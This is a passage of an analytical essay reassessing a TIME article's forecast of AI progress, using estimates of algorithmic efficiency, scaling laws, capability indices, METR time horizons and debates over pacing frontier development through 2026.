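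Erdil and Besiroglu found no statistically significant improvement in how efficiently algorithms used data, which is the more important result for the data shortage. Their best estimate was a gain of 38% a year, but the interval ran from a loss of 47% to a gain of 134%. Henshall reported that more than three quarters of algorithmic progress had reduced the compute needed, and suggested that more of it might reduce the data needed once data became scarce. This is possible, since researchers had less reason to economize on data while compute was the tighter limit, but Erdil and Besiroglu's study offers little evidence that they could.

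### Later estimates

Researchers have since produced estimates for language models:

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* | Language models including post-training, a rough guess | 4.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across many benchmarks | About 6× |
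| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | Matching an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

The estimate of about threefold a year, or a doubling about every eight months, is close to the figure for image recognition. Henshall's number therefore turned out to be reasonable for language models, though he gave no reason in the article to expect that.

Higher estimates partly reflect a broader definition of progress. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, which left out the gains from reinforcement learning. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, puts overall progress at about 4.5-fold a year, but progress on pretraining loss alone at somewhat less than threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale and compares models' scores with their training compute. It concludes that the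 compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The analysis selects the models that reached each level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them. On LessWrong, one reader objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The reader argued that both had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. Reasoning models further complicate the comparison because they use more compute when answering questions, which a measure of training compute leaves out.

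The figure is still useful for estimating how soon other developers can reproduce a leading model's abilities. But it is a poor replacement for the nine months in Henshall's article, which is about how quickly the best models would improve.

"Algorithmic progress" is also a slightly misleading name, because the savings these studies measure come from better data as well as better algorithms, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two by training small models with different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets made compute 12 times as effective over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as effective. Together, they made compute about 1.9 times as effective each year.

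This does not contradict Erdil and Besiroglu, who asked whether newer algorithms got more out of each image, while Patel and Han asked how much developers gained from better collections of text. Patel and Han's result suggests that filtering and selecting text can provide much of the gain that Henshall expected from algorithms. But they used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and tested the models on fairly easy questions, so their results may not hold for the largest models.

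### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, they found that the Transformer made compute about 6 times as effective at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as effective at 10^17. They extrapolated a 91-fold gain at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer.

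*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes another large gain in 2022, when developers corrected a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Researchers at DeepMind showed that many models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The rule of 20 tokens per connection comes from their work. The correction saved compute but increased the demand for text, which made the data shortage worse.

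Gains of this kind weaken Henshall's case that several separate trends support continued progress. If algorithms become more valuable as training runs grow, a slowdown in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. Sevilla predicted a period in which compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper, and progress during that period could then be slower than the nine-month figure implies.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is small over short periods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. When tested at the original scale, they are 2.5 times as efficient. The difference is modest because compute has only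 tripled. This is a good reason to trust year-to-year comparisons more than estimates that span a decade, during which compute grew by a factor of many thousands.

### Whether scale or algorithms matter more

Epoch's researchers have generally found that scale contributed more than algorithms. Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that growth in compute had improved language models more than better algorithms had. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the two contributed roughly equally overall, though algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute mattered more later.

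Kaplan reached a different conclusion in December 2026, writing that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish likewise attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家. McCandlish added that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI systems take over more of the algorithm research.

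Part of the disagreement arises because the figures come from different dates. In Henshall's figures, compute doubles twice a year and algorithms add another 1.33 doublings a year, so algorithms account for 40% of the growth in effective compute. In Epoch AI's more recent figures, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, which raises the share to 53%. The share would be higher still for a company whose training runs grew more slowly than the industry's largest.

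Epoch AI's sixfold estimate may also be too low. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for recent models, as McCandlish said they had for Anthropic's, they have attributed to compute some gains that came from better algorithms. But Anthropic may be unusually efficient, so algorithms may have contributed less elsewhere.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. Barnett still thought compute limits alone were unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.

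Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives research compute a larger role. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling only the labour, whether human or AI, makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling only the compute makes it about 1.4 times as fast. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but Tadepalli argued that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute a company would buy to test its researchers' additional ideas. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithmic progress may therefore depend on spending that none of the four charts shows.

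## Whether AI capabilities kept improving

Henshall's first premise was that increasing the inputs to AI systems makes them more capable. In 2023 the best evidence for this came from *scaling laws*, which none of the article's four charts showed. These are formulas that relate a model's prediction error to the compute and data used to train it.

### How much a larger training run buys

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that more data and compute improved image, speech and language systems by predictable amounts, according to Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, another TIME article. OpenAI found the same pattern in 2020 and gave it its name. For language models, the relationship is roughly

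loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as compute increases. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the model's starting size. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Sevilla told Henshall that larger models had not brought diminishing returns. By this formula, returns have always diminished, because each equal reduction in loss costs several times as much as the one before. Sevilla's remark makes more sense as a claim about usefulness. A slightly lower loss may be the difference between a model that writes broken programs and one that writes working ones, and a company might gladly pay ten times as much for that. But scaling laws predict only the loss, not what a model will be able to do. When OpenAI published its loss figures in 2026, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment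 quoted on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

The formula also implies that steady progress requires such fast growth in compute. The loss falls by about 7% a year if compute grows fourfold each year, but by only about 2% if compute grows 1.5-fold, as in the slower phase Sevilla expected.

### The debate over a wall in 2024

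In November 2024 several news organisations reported that leading developers were getting less from larger models than they had hoped. The Information described doubts at OpenAI about Orion, an unreleased model that had disappointed in internal tests. Sutskever now thought the gains from bigger models had levelled off. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry who had been warning since 2022 that progress would hit a wall, told Booth, "Now it seems like we are stuck." Release schedules fit these reports. Anthropic had updated its medium-sized Sonnet model twice since March but not the larger Opus, and Google had updated Gemini Pro but not Gemini Ultra.

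Amodei replied that at every stage people had found a new reason to expect scaling to end, and that they had been wrong often enough that he expected it to continue. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI thought developers had to find different innovations with every tenfold increase in scale, so scale alone might not be enough, but progress overall need not slow down.

Sevilla pointed out that GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and had come out 33 months later. Another increase of that size would take up to a million chips, more than any known cluster contained, so nobody had yet tried the experiment that would have settled the argument. Most of the participants also had a stake in the outcome. Amodei's company depended on continued progress, while Sutskever's new company had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less.

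The idea of a wall soon appeared in policy research. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new AI laws largely assumed that more pretraining would make systems more capable, just as companies were turning to other methods.

### Measuring progress across many tests

As the levelling curves in TIME's fourth chart illustrate, a single benchmark cannot settle whether progress has slowed. Researchers get around this by estimating an underlying ability from many tests of different difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the formula for a set of mathematics questions is

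probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each further unit of ability raises its success rate to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. The first unit adds 23 percentage points and the fourth only 3, so a score can level off while ability keeps rising steadily. Harder questions still show that progress because the model has room to improve on them.

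The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks in this way. Its units are arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These are some of the record scores in a table that Epoch AI compiled around the end of 2025:

| Date | Best model so far | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 |
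| December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |

The record score hardly moved in the eight months after Henshall's article, so anyone checking the forecast in April 2024 could reasonably have called it wrong, although the margins of error are wide (GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 115 to 133). The record then rose by 15 points in the next eight months. Marcus's comment about being stuck appeared less than four weeks before the version of o1 in the table.

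Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the record has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. However, an earlier Epoch AI analysis put the change of pace in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

In a study from April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted the curves to early data and compared how well they predicted the results of later models. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: the ECI, the mathematics index and METR's measure of task length. Two separate straight lines described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving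 two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

The fourth measure, a set of programming problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

METR's measure, the *time horizon*, is easier to interpret than an index. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. In early 2026 it published version 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. On this version, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, according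 to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. The earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the time horizon sped up by only 40%, so the size of the acceleration depends a good deal on the period and the version of the test.

By November 2026, METR was having trouble finding tasks hard enough to test AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that models were quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

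### A source of progress missing from the article

Henshall's article does not mention reinforcement learning or the possibility that a model could do better by working longer on each question. Epoch had published a report on the second idea in July 2023, a month before the article. Sevilla referred to that report when Booth asked about o1-preview, and said researchers already knew such gains were possible.

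The pretraining loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show how much these methods came to matter. Loss leaves out anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
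|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that is about a year and a half of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. The difference was smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

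The results for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had called Orion, help settle the 2024 debate. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so a larger pretraining run still produced a better model. But o1, which came out before GPT-4.5, scored even higher without any improvement in loss. The critics were right that larger pretraining runs had become a less efficient way to improve models than the approach used for o1, but they were wrong to expect AI as a whole to stall.

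In 2024 and 2025, much of the improvement came from a new method, and the growth rates in the article did not indicate when it would arrive. This fits poorly with Henshall's account of why AI improves, though it fits better if "compute" includes what reinforcement learning and long answers use. The narrower idea that bigger training runs on more data would produce most of the gains was wrong.

Pretraining still matters. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before, and Pachocki still considers better prediction the key to understanding the course of AI progress. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the loss curves are comparable between companies.

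### AI research on AI

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

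This estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but that its 80% figure for AI's share was tentative. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

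Another, simpler explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. After METR published its findings, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, examined each company's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's had not changed then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally, and it is not.

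This fits the timing well, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. This does not rule out a growing contribution from AI since then. In August 2026, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, but it had become less sure, partly because its models were nearing the maximum scores on its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026). By November it was telling investors that it might "imminently" reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already reached it.

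### Tasks that are hard to check

All three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately tried to improve AI in these fields, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may be less general than it appears from the main figures. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

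Performance can also vary within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that coding agents were speeding up AI research but still performed unevenly.

Test scores are also an uncertain guide to real ability in biology, the subject of Amodei's warning to the Senate. He saw a substantial risk in the period up to mid-2026. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training significant help in making biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent. Neither company had established that its model could provide such help. Their decisions support Amodei's view of when the danger would become serious enough to act on, but do not confirm the stronger claim that AI would supply every missing step.

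### Extrapolating the trend

Growth in a real system eventually levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. The early part of that curve looks just like growth that will continue indefinitely, so a good fit to past data does not show that a trend will last. This is a sound objection to reading too much into any of the four charts, but it is less useful for forecasting because it does not show when growth will level off. Marcus admitted he had not known when the wall would appear, and the ECI record rose by almost 18 points in the year after he said AI seemed to be stuck.

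In Epoch AI's study, a pair of straight lines fitted best overall, but several accelerating curves fitted each individual measure about as well. Forecasts depend heavily on which of these is used, because they diverge enormously within a few years. Cotra describes an extreme case in which simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if AI keeps speeding up AI research and the gains compound.

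A slowdown in compute is easier to reason about. On Epoch AI's figures, compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make it six times as effective each year, so effective compute grows thirtyfold. Suppose capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute doubles. If companies stopped increasing their spending, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving as before, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, and capability would rise at about 65% of its present pace. But algorithmic research also needs compute. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, capability would rise at 25% of its present pace. Gains that now take a year would therefore take between a year and a half and four years.

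Gains from reinforcement learning could slow sooner, once it uses much of a company's compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in task length would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The ECI trend showed no such slowdown by November 2026, perhaps because pretraining was improving quickly again.

Progress could also slow because developers choose to slow it. Henshall did not consider this, although thousands of people had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In 2026 the idea gained support from the people running the laboratories. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who was in the lead. By September Amodei was calling for coordination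 to "pace the frontier". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* supported his proposal with figures on how much of the company's research AI was doing and how well people supervised it.

Pachocki proposed a more specific scheme in November. Each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman endorsed the idea of common limits, and said the laboratories had already agreed to develop safety standards under the White House Accords.

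Kaplan welcomed the data but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, and developers can change the figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. A limit might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considered potentially more dangerous, as oaoage reports. Kaplan preferred to track a combination of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The table of OpenAI's models supports part of Kaplan's objection. A limit that stopped loss from falling below GPT-4o's level would have blocked GPT-4.5 but not o1.
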